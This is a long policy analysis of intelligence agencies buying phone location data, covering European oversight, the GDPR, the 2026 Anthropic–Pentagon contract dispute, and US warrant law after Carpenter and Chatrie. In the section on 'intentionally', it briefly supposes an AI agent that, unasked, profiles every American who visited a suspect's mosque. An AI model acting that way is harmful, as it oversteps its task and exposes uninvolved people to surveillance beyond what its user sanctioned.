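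Overseers with access to logs may also lack adequate tools to analyse them. One delegation had the logs but no software to analyse them. Another country's law obliges the services to supply such software, but the overseers found what they received inadequate. Logs on a vendor's servers are even harder to get. The only participant who discussed them said the government would not let overseers see them. This matters for tools such as Webloc, where the data may never leave the vendor's systems.

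Seven delegations said they had the authority to audit transfers of purchased data. Five said they had never done so, two had audited data sharing only in other contexts, and two did not answer. The finding that nobody has audited these transfers therefore depends partly on counting the two missing answers as a no.

The participants answered as individuals, not on behalf of their institutions. Interface kept them anonymous, so readers can't tell which country has which gap. But the sample includes some of the world's most closely regulated intelligence services, so oversight in other countries is probably weaker. Some participants doubted that they needed to see contracts, because reviewing them could slow the services down and their own offices were short of staff. Others said contracts gave them clues about where to look next.

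### Norway

Norwegian law generally bars the Norwegian Intelligence Service, which deals with foreign threats, from using its collection methods on people in Norway. The service bought metadata in bulk from companies. Metadata is information about a communication, such as its sender, time or location, but not its content. The service argued that the ban did not cover some of these purchases because buying data was not one of the "intrusive methods" the law regulates.

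The EOS Committee, which Norway's parliament appoints to oversee the services, disagreed, and its *Annual report 2022* (2023) explains why. The law already regulates the collection of openly available information, because many small facts can intrude on someone's privacy once a state combines them, even if the person published each one. The committee thought bought metadata could intrude in the same way, and that combining several sources could identify people in datasets that began as anonymous. It concluded that the service could buy such data only under the law's rules for intrusive methods.

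The EOS Committee rejected the service's legal argument and urged it to reconsider. Interface describes this as a finding that the purchases were unlawful, which is slightly stronger than what the committee said. The service did reconsider, and according to the committee's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it and the defence ministry now accept that a purchase normally counts as collecting openly available information, and that the ban on collection in Norway applies. The committee brought about this change without the power to block purchases.

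The new position may protect people in Norway less than it seems to. The law allows the service to collect information on foreign matters from open sources even when the information concerns people in Norway. The service may search bulk data for a person in Norway only if this is "strictly necessary", but the service and the ministry say this limit does not apply to data from open sources. The committee disagrees. If the service and the ministry are right, classing bought data as open-source information would subject it to the ban on collection but exempt it from the stricter rule on searches. The ministry wanted the law clarified and pointed to a review due by September 2026.

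Overseers would also need to find the relevant searches. In 2022, the service told the committee that it logged every search of its bulk data but had no way to mark those that concerned people in Norway.

Data labelled "metadata" can also include content. The EOS Committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026) describes how the service unlawfully stored email subject lines in bulk alongside metadata. That data came from communications cables, not from a vendor, but purchased data could contain the same mixture.

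### The Netherlands

The Dutch oversight body, the CTIVD, published reviews of data purchases in 2018 and 2024. According to Interface, the reviews show a marked increase in the intelligence services' reliance on private suppliers.

Dutch law gives the intelligence services no specific power to buy data, so they have to fit each purchase under one of four other powers. Two cover collection from open sources, one for occasional and one for systematic collection. The third covers informants, who hand over information voluntarily, and the fourth covers agents, who gather it on a service's instructions. A company that offers a dataset might therefore count as an informant, while one that obtains a dataset on a service's instructions might count as an agent. None of the four powers requires approval from the independent board that must approve hacking and bulk interception.

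In the earlier review, the CTIVD found that the services systematically struggled to choose the right legal ground. It recommended clearer internal policies, and by 2024 the errors had become isolated incidents. The CTIVD still wants a better law, because even when a service follows the existing rules, people may be unable to foresee that it might buy their data.

Most of the datasets described in the 2024 review held tens of millions of records each, and they came mainly from the internal systems of companies and institutions. Interface cites them as an example of data that can originate in illegal leaks. They may be unrelated to advertising, so the review is good evidence that the services acquire data in bulk, but not that they buy phone locations. An earlier CTIVD report comes closer to showing this, as it found that automated tools for searching open sources could reach hundreds of sources,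 including location data and leaked datasets.

The Dutch have done more to control what happens after a purchase. The CTIVD's principle is that "bulk is bulk", so a large dataset needs strong safeguards however a service got it. Since 2020, the services have had to assess how sensitive each bulk dataset is and assign it to one of three access levels, which a minister confirms. They consider whether the data identifies people, gives locations, reveals connections between people or exposes their private lives. A file of phone locations should rank as sensitive on most of these criteria. At the standard level, any analyst who needs the data for a task can use it, and the service must consider every 36 months whether to delete it. At the strictest level, investigators need permission linked to a specific investigation, and the service must consider deletion every 12 months.

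A temporary Dutch law added stronger limits in July 2024. The services must destroy some bulk datasets after 18 months unless a minister allows another 12, and the oversight body, the CTIVD, can order the destruction of data they keep unlawfully. But these limits apply only to datasets obtained through "special powers", such as the use of agents. The legal ground a service chooses for a purchase can therefore affect how long it may keep the data. A wider reform is under way, and the government plans to merge the CTIVD with the board that approves operations in advance.

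### Germany

In December 2025, German media reported on a legal opinion by the non-partisan research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament. Its researchers had found no law that clearly allowed the intelligence services to buy personal data from advertising databases.

The opinion holds that such a purchase interferes with two constitutional rights, the privacy of telecommunications and people's control over information about themselves, so Parliament must authorise it in sufficiently precise terms. According to about:intel, the closest thing to such an authorisation was the general provisions on covert information gathering in the laws that govern the domestic, foreign and military services. None of them mentions buying data, so people can hardly foresee that the services might buy data about them.

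The researchers also argued that a vendor's willingness to sell doesn't make a purchase harmless, because the vendor took no part in the communications that produced the data and can't waive the rights of the people who did. Doubts about whether the data is accurate or was collected legally could make the interference more serious, and in some cases might make a purchase disproportionate even if it served a legitimate aim.

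This is advice to members of parliament, not a court ruling, and it does not establish that any German service has bought such data. The best evidence of such purchases comes from the government, which wrote in an explanatory note to a 2023 bill on the foreign intelligence service, the BND, that new rules on passing on data would also cover data from the purchase of "extensive advertising databases". Germany may therefore have rules for sharing bought data but no clear law that allows the services to buy it.

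Germany's data protection commissioner has also reported that the BND processes large volumes of data, including data on many Germans, without a sound legal basis. Interface thinks this very likely refers to bought data, but that is a guess because the commissioner did not name the source.

The German government is preparing a reform of intelligence law that would give the BND, its foreign intelligence service, more powers. As of January 2026, no draft was public, and press reports on the plans had not mentioned data purchases.

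### Britain

Britain has the most detailed rules of the European countries that Interface compared. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 regulates "bulk personal datasets", large collections of personal data in which most people are of no interest to the intelligence services. To keep and examine one, a service needs a warrant that a minister issues and a judicial commissioner approves. The Act does not restrict how the service acquires the dataset.

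The original Act also failed to require a warrant when a service searched a dataset on a company's servers without copying it. The services, for their part, complained that harmless public datasets required as much paperwork as sensitive ones. Parliament addressed both problems in 2024.

For data in which people have a "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy", the head of the service can now give authorisation instead of a minister. A judicial commissioner must still approve the authorisation, unless a commissioner has already approved the dataset's category. Relevant factors include how sensitive the data is, whether people made it public or consented to its publication, and how widely it already circulates. Critics object that software can infer sensitive facts from data that looks harmless, as researchers did when they inferred a Netflix subscriber's politics from film ratings.

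Phone locations are probably too sensitive for this lighter regime, though a service might argue that app users had consented to sharing them. AI training is a harder case because a service that trains a model on a dataset isn't looking anyone up. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the services, has said that this does not automatically lower the expectation of privacy, and that the model's purpose might raise it.

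The other change requires a warrant to examine datasets on a company's own systems, and took effect in 2025. The warrant lasts up to 12 months. Anyone who examines such data knowing that it is unnecessary or disproportionate can go to prison for up to two years. The regime still has weaknesses:

- One warrant can cover several datasets, including some that did not exist when the minister signed it.
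- According to the government's code of practice, a service needs no such warrant if the company's own employee examines the data and reports back.
- The regime applies only to data that is "not generally available", so a service might argue that it doesn't cover a location feed that any business can buy.

Auditing these searches may be impossible in practice. The Commissioner has acknowledged that the services don't want to leave a trail on a company's systems that reveals whom they are investigating. This secrecy also makes misuse harder for an inspector to detect.

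### The four legal systems compared

Interface set these three European systems beside the American framework for commercially available information.

| Country | Law on buying data | Rules on using it | Independent approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No specific power | Three levels of access, based on sensitivity | None for purchases |
| Britain | No restriction on acquisition | Warrants or authorisations for bulk datasets | Judicial commissioner |
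| United States | Executive policy | Safeguards that each agency chooses | None under the policy |
| Germany | No clear legal basis | Specific rules only for sharing | None specific to purchases |

Britain is the only one of the four countries where someone independent of the government normally has to agree before an intelligence service examines a bulk dataset it has bought. Interface's summary credits both Britain and the Netherlands with rigorous independent approval for sensitive datasets, but its detailed account of Dutch law does not support that claim for purchased datasets.

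Unlike Germany, the United States has published a policy. Congress did not pass it, however, so a president can withdraw it far more easily than a law could be repealed.

### Why the General Data Protection Regulation has not stopped the trade

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) should make much of this data hard to sell. A company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to process personal data, and consent counts only if people know what they are agreeing to. In practice, app users usually tap a button on a banner to get to what they want, such as a weather forecast. They can't give informed consent to the sale of their data to an intelligence service if nobody has told them about the sale.

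Resale makes the law harder to enforce. The app company, the advertising exchange and each broker all need a legal basis for what they do with the data, but a regulator has to trace who sold it to whom before it can show who broke the law. A European authority can fairly easily question an app maker in its own country, such as Wetter Online, but it has much less power over the Florida broker that ended up with the app's data.

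Regulators may also not know that a government is buying, as happened with Webloc in Hungary. One intelligence overseer told Interface that data protection authorities were an underused partner in checking the services. Another said that overseers and data protection authorities could help each other, but that overseers couldn't share classified information. The authorities responsible for data brokers may therefore not know who the brokers' customers are, even when the intelligence overseers do.

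Even perfect enforcement of the GDPR would leave a gap on the buyer's side, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and the GDPR largely exempts intelligence services. A broker could break the regulation by selling a dataset that an intelligence service is free to buy under it. National law has to fill this gap, and the German opinion shows how uncertain that law can be.

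The European Convention on Human Rights is separate from EU law and does cover national security. The EOS Committee relied on the Convention when it considered bulk data from foreign intelligence services, and argued that a service must not use a foreign partner to get around limits on its own collection. The same reasoning seems to apply to a vendor, although the committee was not discussing purchases there.

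### The argument that hostile states buy the data too

Intelligence services argue that strict rules would leave them knowing less than their adversaries, who can get the same data on the market with few restrictions. An overseer told Interface that services often make this complaint and would fight a law that was too prescriptive.

Interface answers that the same market exposes the services' own staff. The reporters who obtained 3.6 billion locations in Germany found people who worked in intelligence, and a hostile state could do the same. It could use visits to a clinic or a brothel for blackmail, or guards' movements to find out when a building is unprotected. When a service buys data, the vendor may also be able to work out from its searches whom it is interested in, and a hostile state could plant false records in the data.

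This reply is a stronger argument against the market than against any single purchase. If the BND stopped buying, brokers would still sell its employees' locations to others. A service could even be justified in buying a dataset to find out which of its own staff appear in it. But that purpose would justify searching the data for its employees' phones, not for those of journalists or protesters.

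The services also do not explain in their argument how buying the data would protect anyone from an adversary who has it. Restricting sales would protect people more, because it would make the data harder for both sides to get. A determined foreign service could still hack a broker or collect data from the advertising auctions through a front company, but that would take more effort than placing an order.

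## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that buys records on millions of people needs some way to analyse the data, so AI companies have a say in how it is used. In early 2026, the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Much of the dispute was about whether the military could use Claude to analyse data bought from brokers.

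### How the talks failed

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the negotiations that followed.

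In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be designated a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

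Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

By then the two sides had apparently settled some of their differences. The Decoder, summarising reports in the *Atlantic* and the *New York Times*, writes that the Pentagon was ready to remove phrases such as "as appropriate", which had weakened its promises in earlier drafts, but still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data on Americans. *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* (Bang and Gallagher) cites a *Times* report that Anthropic would let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but not on unclassified commercial data about Americans.

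The Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, gave a similar account on a podcast. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had not wanted the military to use its AI to "bulk collect public information on people". Agencies often describe bought data as public, so his remark fits the press reports.

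### Amodei's argument

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the administration's name for the Defense Department, explained why the existing law did not reassure him. His argument has four premises:

1. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.
2. Each record reveals little on its own.
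3. AI can assemble the records into a comprehensive picture of any person's life.
4. It can do so automatically and on a massive scale.

He concluded that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, and that Anthropic should not help with such surveillance.

Agencies do buy such records without warrants, but calling the practice legal is a slight overstatement. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that no independent court had ruled on it as of March 2026. Amodei's argument still works if agencies act as though the purchases are legal, and they do.

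The second premise has exceptions, such as records from a gay dating app. These exceptions strengthen Amodei's concern because they make a profile easier to build.

The evidence that AI can assemble a picture of someone's life is good but incomplete. A few places and times can single out a phone, and Lermen and colleagues' agent identified 67% of the Hacker News users it examined. But the evidence doesn't show that the picture would be "comprehensive" or that AI could assemble one for "any person". Many people appear only sparsely in brokers' data, and models often guess people's politics wrongly. The experiments also tested the steps separately, and none used a model to turn a broker's file into full profiles and then checked those profiles with the people described.

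The claim about scale is convincing on cost. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost $1 to $4 per person. At that rate, profiling 260 million American adults would cost roughly $260 million to $1 billion, which the Pentagon could afford. This estimate is rough because the agent worked from public posts, not a broker's files. Accuracy is a bigger problem. If 5% of the profiles were seriously wrong, 13 million people would be affected.

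Amodei also had a more practical objection. Anthropic told the Pentagon that using Claude for domestic surveillance could result in "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". This would be a problem even if every official involved meant to follow the law.

### Whether analysing bought data is surveillance

The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibits what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that domestic surveillance was "not our business" and that the Pentagon was not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

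If mass surveillance is already illegal, a clause banning it should not restrict the Pentagon any further. Laperruque infers from the Pentagon's resistance that it considers some mass surveillance legal. The Pentagon may also have objected to a supplier setting any limits at all. Michael complained that he could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people might need. Both explanations could be true, but the reported demand to analyse bulk data supports Laperruque's.

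Anthropic and the Pentagon could both say they opposed mass surveillance because they meant different things by it. According to Just Security, the Pentagon does not count its bulk purchases as mass domestic surveillance. Laperruque says the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already has. Under these definitions, an agency could buy location records for a whole city and use a model to profile every resident, and neither step would count as surveillance. Amodei was concerned about the resulting profiles, regardless of how the government got the data.

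The government's distinction is much less reassuring if software can read everything an agency collects. It made more sense when people had to search the data, because an agency could collect far more than its analysts could read.

Michael also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, since AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet themselves. His objection is reasonable for some uses. Pirate Wires reports that the Pentagon uses commercial data to fine-tune its AI systems and to understand how people generally behave. A ban on all analysis of bought data about Americans would stop these uses, even though they need not involve looking anyone up. A ban on profiling or searching for individual Americans would address Amodei's concern while blocking fewer other uses.

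### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but did not mention purchased data.

After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced additional terms on 2 March. These bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

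In May 2026, the Pentagon announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". On its own, that phrase adds no limit beyond the law. Just Security writes that AI companies other than Anthropic have mostly gone along with the Pentagon's view that no further restriction is needed.

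The table applies a plain reading of three kinds of terms to three requests that an analyst might make using bought data.

| Request | "Lawful use" only | Anthropic's ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" | OpenAI's March terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile one named citizen | Allowed if the Pentagon's own rules permit it | Probably allowed, because one person is not "mass" | Prohibited |
| List everyone at a rally in the US | Allowed if the Pentagon's own rules permit it | Probably prohibited | Probably prohibited, but open to dispute |
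| Search foreign data that includes Americans | Allowed | May depend on how many Americans it includes | Probably allowed |

OpenAI's terms apply most clearly when an analyst searches for a named citizen, because the analyst is deliberately looking for an American and the terms cover the "use" of bought data as well as its purchase. They also protect a single dissident better than Anthropic's wording does, because they do not require the surveillance to be on a mass scale.

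The rally is a harder case. The analyst wants to know who attended, which most people would call surveillance. But the search starts with a place, and its result may be a list of advertising IDs. A government lawyer could argue that such a list is anonymous, as ICE officials argued about their own location data, or that a single search is not "tracking" or "monitoring". Laperruque notes that the laws named in the contract generally do not define those two words. The anonymity argument is weak, but OpenAI might still have to defeat it in court.

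The terms probably offer little protection when the data is foreign. Laperruque cites the Muslim prayer app whose location data reached US Special Operations Command. If 1% of its 98 million users were American, the military would have received data on nearly a million Americans without seeking it. An analyst who then searched the file for one of them by name would be making the first kind of request, which the terms prohibit.

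### What "intentionally" leaves open

The word "intentionally" may excuse an official who knows that a search will expose many Americans but is looking for something else. It may also excuse results that nobody asked for. Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the agent decides to profile every American who visited the same mosque as the suspect. The analyst did not intend to monitor those Americans, and it is unclear whether the agent's choice would count as intentional under a contract. Anthropic similarly warned that Claude might collect more than the user intended.

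Intent is also difficult to prove because the best evidence, an analyst's instructions and reasons for the search, may be classified. A limit on what the system produces would be easier to check. For example, a contract could prohibit using the system to produce a profile of any American from purchased data without a court order, whatever the analyst intended.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This protection matters because those agencies buy a lot of data. But Laperruque asks whether they could get around this limit by having another part of the Pentagon run searches for them, or by using the system through a joint task force.

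### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Neither case was about whether the government may analyse data it has bought.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. A Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin also cited an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, which said, "I think we are very close here." She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

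On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two courts also disagreed about the motive. The appeals court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

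On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample.

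If the September ruling stands, other suppliers will have less bargaining power. Anthropic argues that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A company that wants a strict clause on bought data would have to weigh the risk of losing its other military business as well.

### The June 2026 memorandum

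The president can also set rules for every national security agency. On 5 June 2026, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying framework. According to Just Security, the new memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law when using AI, but does not specify how.

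The details were due in September 2026, in a framework on governance and safeguards. It is unclear whether the administration met that deadline. The memorandum's general promise to obey privacy law does not settle the dispute over bought data, because the agencies already say their purchases are legal.

### Contracts as a safeguard

A contract can take effect much faster than a law. OpenAI announced its clause on purchased data two days after publishing its original terms. A company can also insist on limits that a divided legislature would not pass.

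An AI company may be unable to tell whether its customer is keeping their agreement. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or enforce its restrictions technically. OpenAI should be able to see more, because it runs its models in the cloud with its own safety software and has staff with security clearances. But a request to list the phones inside a boundary looks much the same whether the boundary surrounds a foreign military base or an American rally, so the software would have to check the location to distinguish them.

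Enforcement also depends on OpenAI's willingness to act. The company says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would then lose a major customer.

The government can also find another supplier, as it did within hours of Anthropic's refusal, or run an open-weight model itself. For some searches, a tool such as Webloc would be enough. A Pentagon contract does not bind ICE or the FBI, which have more reason to investigate people in the United States.

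Michael objected that such limits are undemocratic. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he argued that no company should dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". This objection would be stronger if the government had no other supplier. A company that declines to sell a service does not stop the government from buying it from a competitor.

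EFF also says Congress and the courts should set the limits, but it wants much stricter laws, while Michael considers the existing ones sufficient. Amodei agrees that the responsibility lies with legislators, saying of domestic mass surveillance and the government's purchases of bulk data, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job."

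## Whether buying location data requires a warrant in the United States

As of July 2026, no court appeared to have directly decided whether US agencies need a warrant to buy phone location data, according to Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*. The Supreme Court has ruled twice on phone location data that police obtained through legal demands, in 2018 and on 29 June 2026. The government lost both times, but neither case involved a purchase.

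### Privacy in records that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. A court first asks whether the government carried out a search. If police searched for evidence of a crime, they generally needed a warrant. A judge can issue a warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence, and the warrant must specify what police may search.

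Judges originally decided whether the government had carried out a search by looking for a physical intrusion, such as entering a house. But in *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that investigators had carried out a search when they recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth without going inside. Under the test that came out of the case, the government carries out a search if it intrudes on something a person seeks to keep private and society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

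Two cases in the 1970s took this protection away from many business records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators got a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a phone company gave them the numbers a man had dialled. The Court held that neither man had a reasonable expectation of privacy in this information, because each had voluntarily given it to a company and taken the risk that the company would pass it to the government. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it strictly today, it would remove protection from emails, photos and most other things that people store with technology companies.

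### *Carpenter* and a week of phone records

Police investigating a series of Radio Shack robberies suspected Timothy Carpenter and, without a warrant, made his phone companies hand over records of the cell sites his phone had connected to. A 1986 law allowed this if they showed reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to the investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. The records gave his location about 101 times a day, to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, and placed his phone near four of the robberies.

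The Supreme Court held five to four in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government conducted a search when it obtained a suspect's phone location records from his wireless carriers. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the third-party doctrine did not apply because a record of someone's movements reveals far more than a list of dialled numbers. He also reasoned that people do not really choose to share this record, since a phone produces it automatically and modern life is hard without a phone.

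Roberts called the decision narrow. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in place and did not decide whether police could get less than seven days of records without a warrant. Justice Anthony Kennedy, one of the four dissenters, called the time limit arbitrary and pointed out that bank records can also show which political and religious groups people support.

### *Chatrie* and two hours of phone locations

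On 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but the robber had appeared to be talking on a phone, so they got a geofence warrant ordering Google to reveal which phones had been nearby. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how Google supplied the data in three steps.

| Step | What Google gave the police | Users |
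|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations within 150 metres of the credit union over one hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Locations anywhere over two hours, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names and contact details | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area immediately afterwards.

The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes to within 20 metres and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, held that the police had carried out a search. She reasoned that this data was even more revealing than Carpenter's phone records, and that users treated it as their own, like a diary.

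The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that even two hours can show who visited a psychiatrist or went to a political rally. She also thought the short period gave little protection, because the police could choose any two hours from a complete record.

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompts people to do this and warns Android users that their devices won't "work correctly" without it. Google didn't explain in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the government might get the data. Almost everything people do on a smartphone also requires them to opt in to something. She concluded that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

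Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but rejected the *Katz* test. He thought the location data was Chatrie's own property because Google's terms called it "your" information and let him edit, export or delete it.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that Chatrie had voluntarily given Google the data and that two hours of data from around a public place revealed much less than Carpenter's records. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with most of his argument. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent that said the Court should not have taken the case. The vote was 6–3, but only Alito and Barrett argued that no search had taken place.

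The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court, which must consider whether each of the three steps had probable cause and was specific enough. Chatrie may still lose, because courts can admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the police relied on it in good faith. Alito put Chatrie's chances of getting the evidence excluded at "virtually zero".

Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were invalid, because the warrant let police choose whose data to examine more closely. Officers had first asked for further data on all 19 users and accepted fewer only because Google insisted. An officer searching a tool such as Webloc doesn't need a company's agreement to examine someone's data more closely.

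The ruling has little direct effect on Google, which received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020 and was the only company known to respond to them. In July 2025, Google moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Police who want to know which phones were near a place therefore have more reason to buy location data from brokers, so the law on purchases matters more than it did when the case began.

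### Sales to the government in the *Chatrie* opinion

Kagan's opinion does not mention data brokers or government purchases, and its wording gives some support to both sides. She wrote in one place that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location data, which would not describe a purchase, and elsewhere that they carry out a search when they "acquire" or "access" it, which would include buying it. These verbs are weak evidence, because nobody had asked the Court to decide about purchases and she had no reason to consider purchases when choosing her words.

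Her reasoning about consent is more helpful to opponents of purchases. She rejected the idea that phone users share private information with companies in a way that lets it be "freely passed on to the government", and a voluntary sale is one way of passing it on. A lower court could still treat her statement as a comment on Google's case rather than a rule about brokers.

### The argument for purchases

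Agencies and their defenders have made several points that together form an argument for buying location data without a warrant:

1. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concern data that the government compelled a company to hand over.
2. A broker that sells data parts with it freely.
3. Anyone can buy the same data.
4. Users agreed to share their location when they accepted an app's terms.

The conclusion is that buying the data is not a search.

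The first premise accurately describes both cases. The Defense Intelligence Agency relied on it in 2021, when it told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*. But in both cases, the Court's reasons concerned how much the data revealed and whether people had really shared it, and payment changes neither. Laperruque and Ringrose argue in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (2026) that it would make little sense for protection to depend on whether the government paid.

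Laperruque, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, compares buying the data to police paying a landlord $100 for a key to a tenant's home. The comparison is imperfect because the home is clearly the tenant's, while a broker regards its files as its own. Alito's example of a travel agency, which keeps a record of a customer's trips under a contract and uses it for its own business, suits the government better. However, the phone records in *Carpenter* also belonged to the phone companies, and the Court still protected them.

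The second premise is probably the government's strongest. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so a broker does not violate it by collecting or selling data. *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article, calls this the "state action problem" in its title. There are two possible answers:

- **The broker may be working for the government.** A private company's search counts as the government's if the company acts as its agent. This could apply to a vendor that runs a search at an agency's request, but it fits less well when an agency buys a file that a broker had already compiled for advertisers.
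- **The agency may carry out its own search after the sale.** Gorsuch thought the police searched Chatrie's data a second time when they examined what Google had sent. But he relied on the data being Chatrie's property. People usually cannot view or edit a broker's records about them, so their claim to own those records is weaker.

The third premise is only partly true. Reporters in Germany got billions of phone locations from a broker, but Venntel sells only to public-sector customers. The premise also has a legal problem. Senator Tom Cotton compared bought data to rubbish left on the kerb, which the Court has allowed police to search. But if a market in secretly collected data were enough to end everyone's expectation of privacy, companies could remove a constitutional right by starting to sell.

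Of the premises, *Chatrie* weakens the fourth most. Kerr (2026), *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, argued that Chatrie had no protection because he voluntarily turned on Location History, but the majority disagreed. Someone who shares their location with a weather app to get a forecast has an even stronger claim to protection, because they may never have heard of the broker that ends up with the data, whereas Google's users knew they were dealing with Google.

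### Anonymous and patchy data

ICE has also argued that purchased location data differs from the data in *Carpenter* because it comes with an advertising ID instead of a name or phone number. *DHS is Circumventing Constitution by Buying Data* (Venkatesh and Yu, 2026) reports that this argument appears in a two-page legal memo that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained through a lawsuit. The memo is heavily redacted, so ICE may have had better arguments that the public cannot see.

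The argument that data without names needs no warrant was already weak, because an advertising ID is often easy to link to a person. *Chatrie* weakens it further. Google's data had no names in the first two steps, yet the Court told the appeals court to check whether the warrant was valid "at each step of the search process". That instruction would make little sense if the first two steps needed no warrant. But the majority did not discuss anonymity separately, so the government can still argue that the question is open.

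A better distinction may be that brokers' data is patchier.

| | Phone company records in *Carpenter* | Google's data in *Chatrie* | Brokers' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One-eighth to four square miles | About 20 metres | From about a metre to the nearest city |
| Locations per day | 101 | About 720 | Five or six on average in the German sample |

The government could argue that five locations a day fall far short of the "near perfect surveillance" that worried the Court in *Carpenter*. This argument would probably fail for a phone with accurate records, though it might succeed for one that appears only in rough positions. That rate produces about 1,800 locations in a year, while two hours of Google's data contains about 60, and the *Chatrie* majority refused to make protection depend on how much information the police get.

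The government's case is considerably weaker than it was before June 2026. It now depends mainly on the claim that a willing seller makes a constitutional difference. A court that follows the reasoning in *Chatrie* would probably reject that claim, but one that confines the ruling to its facts could accept it.

### The gap in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act

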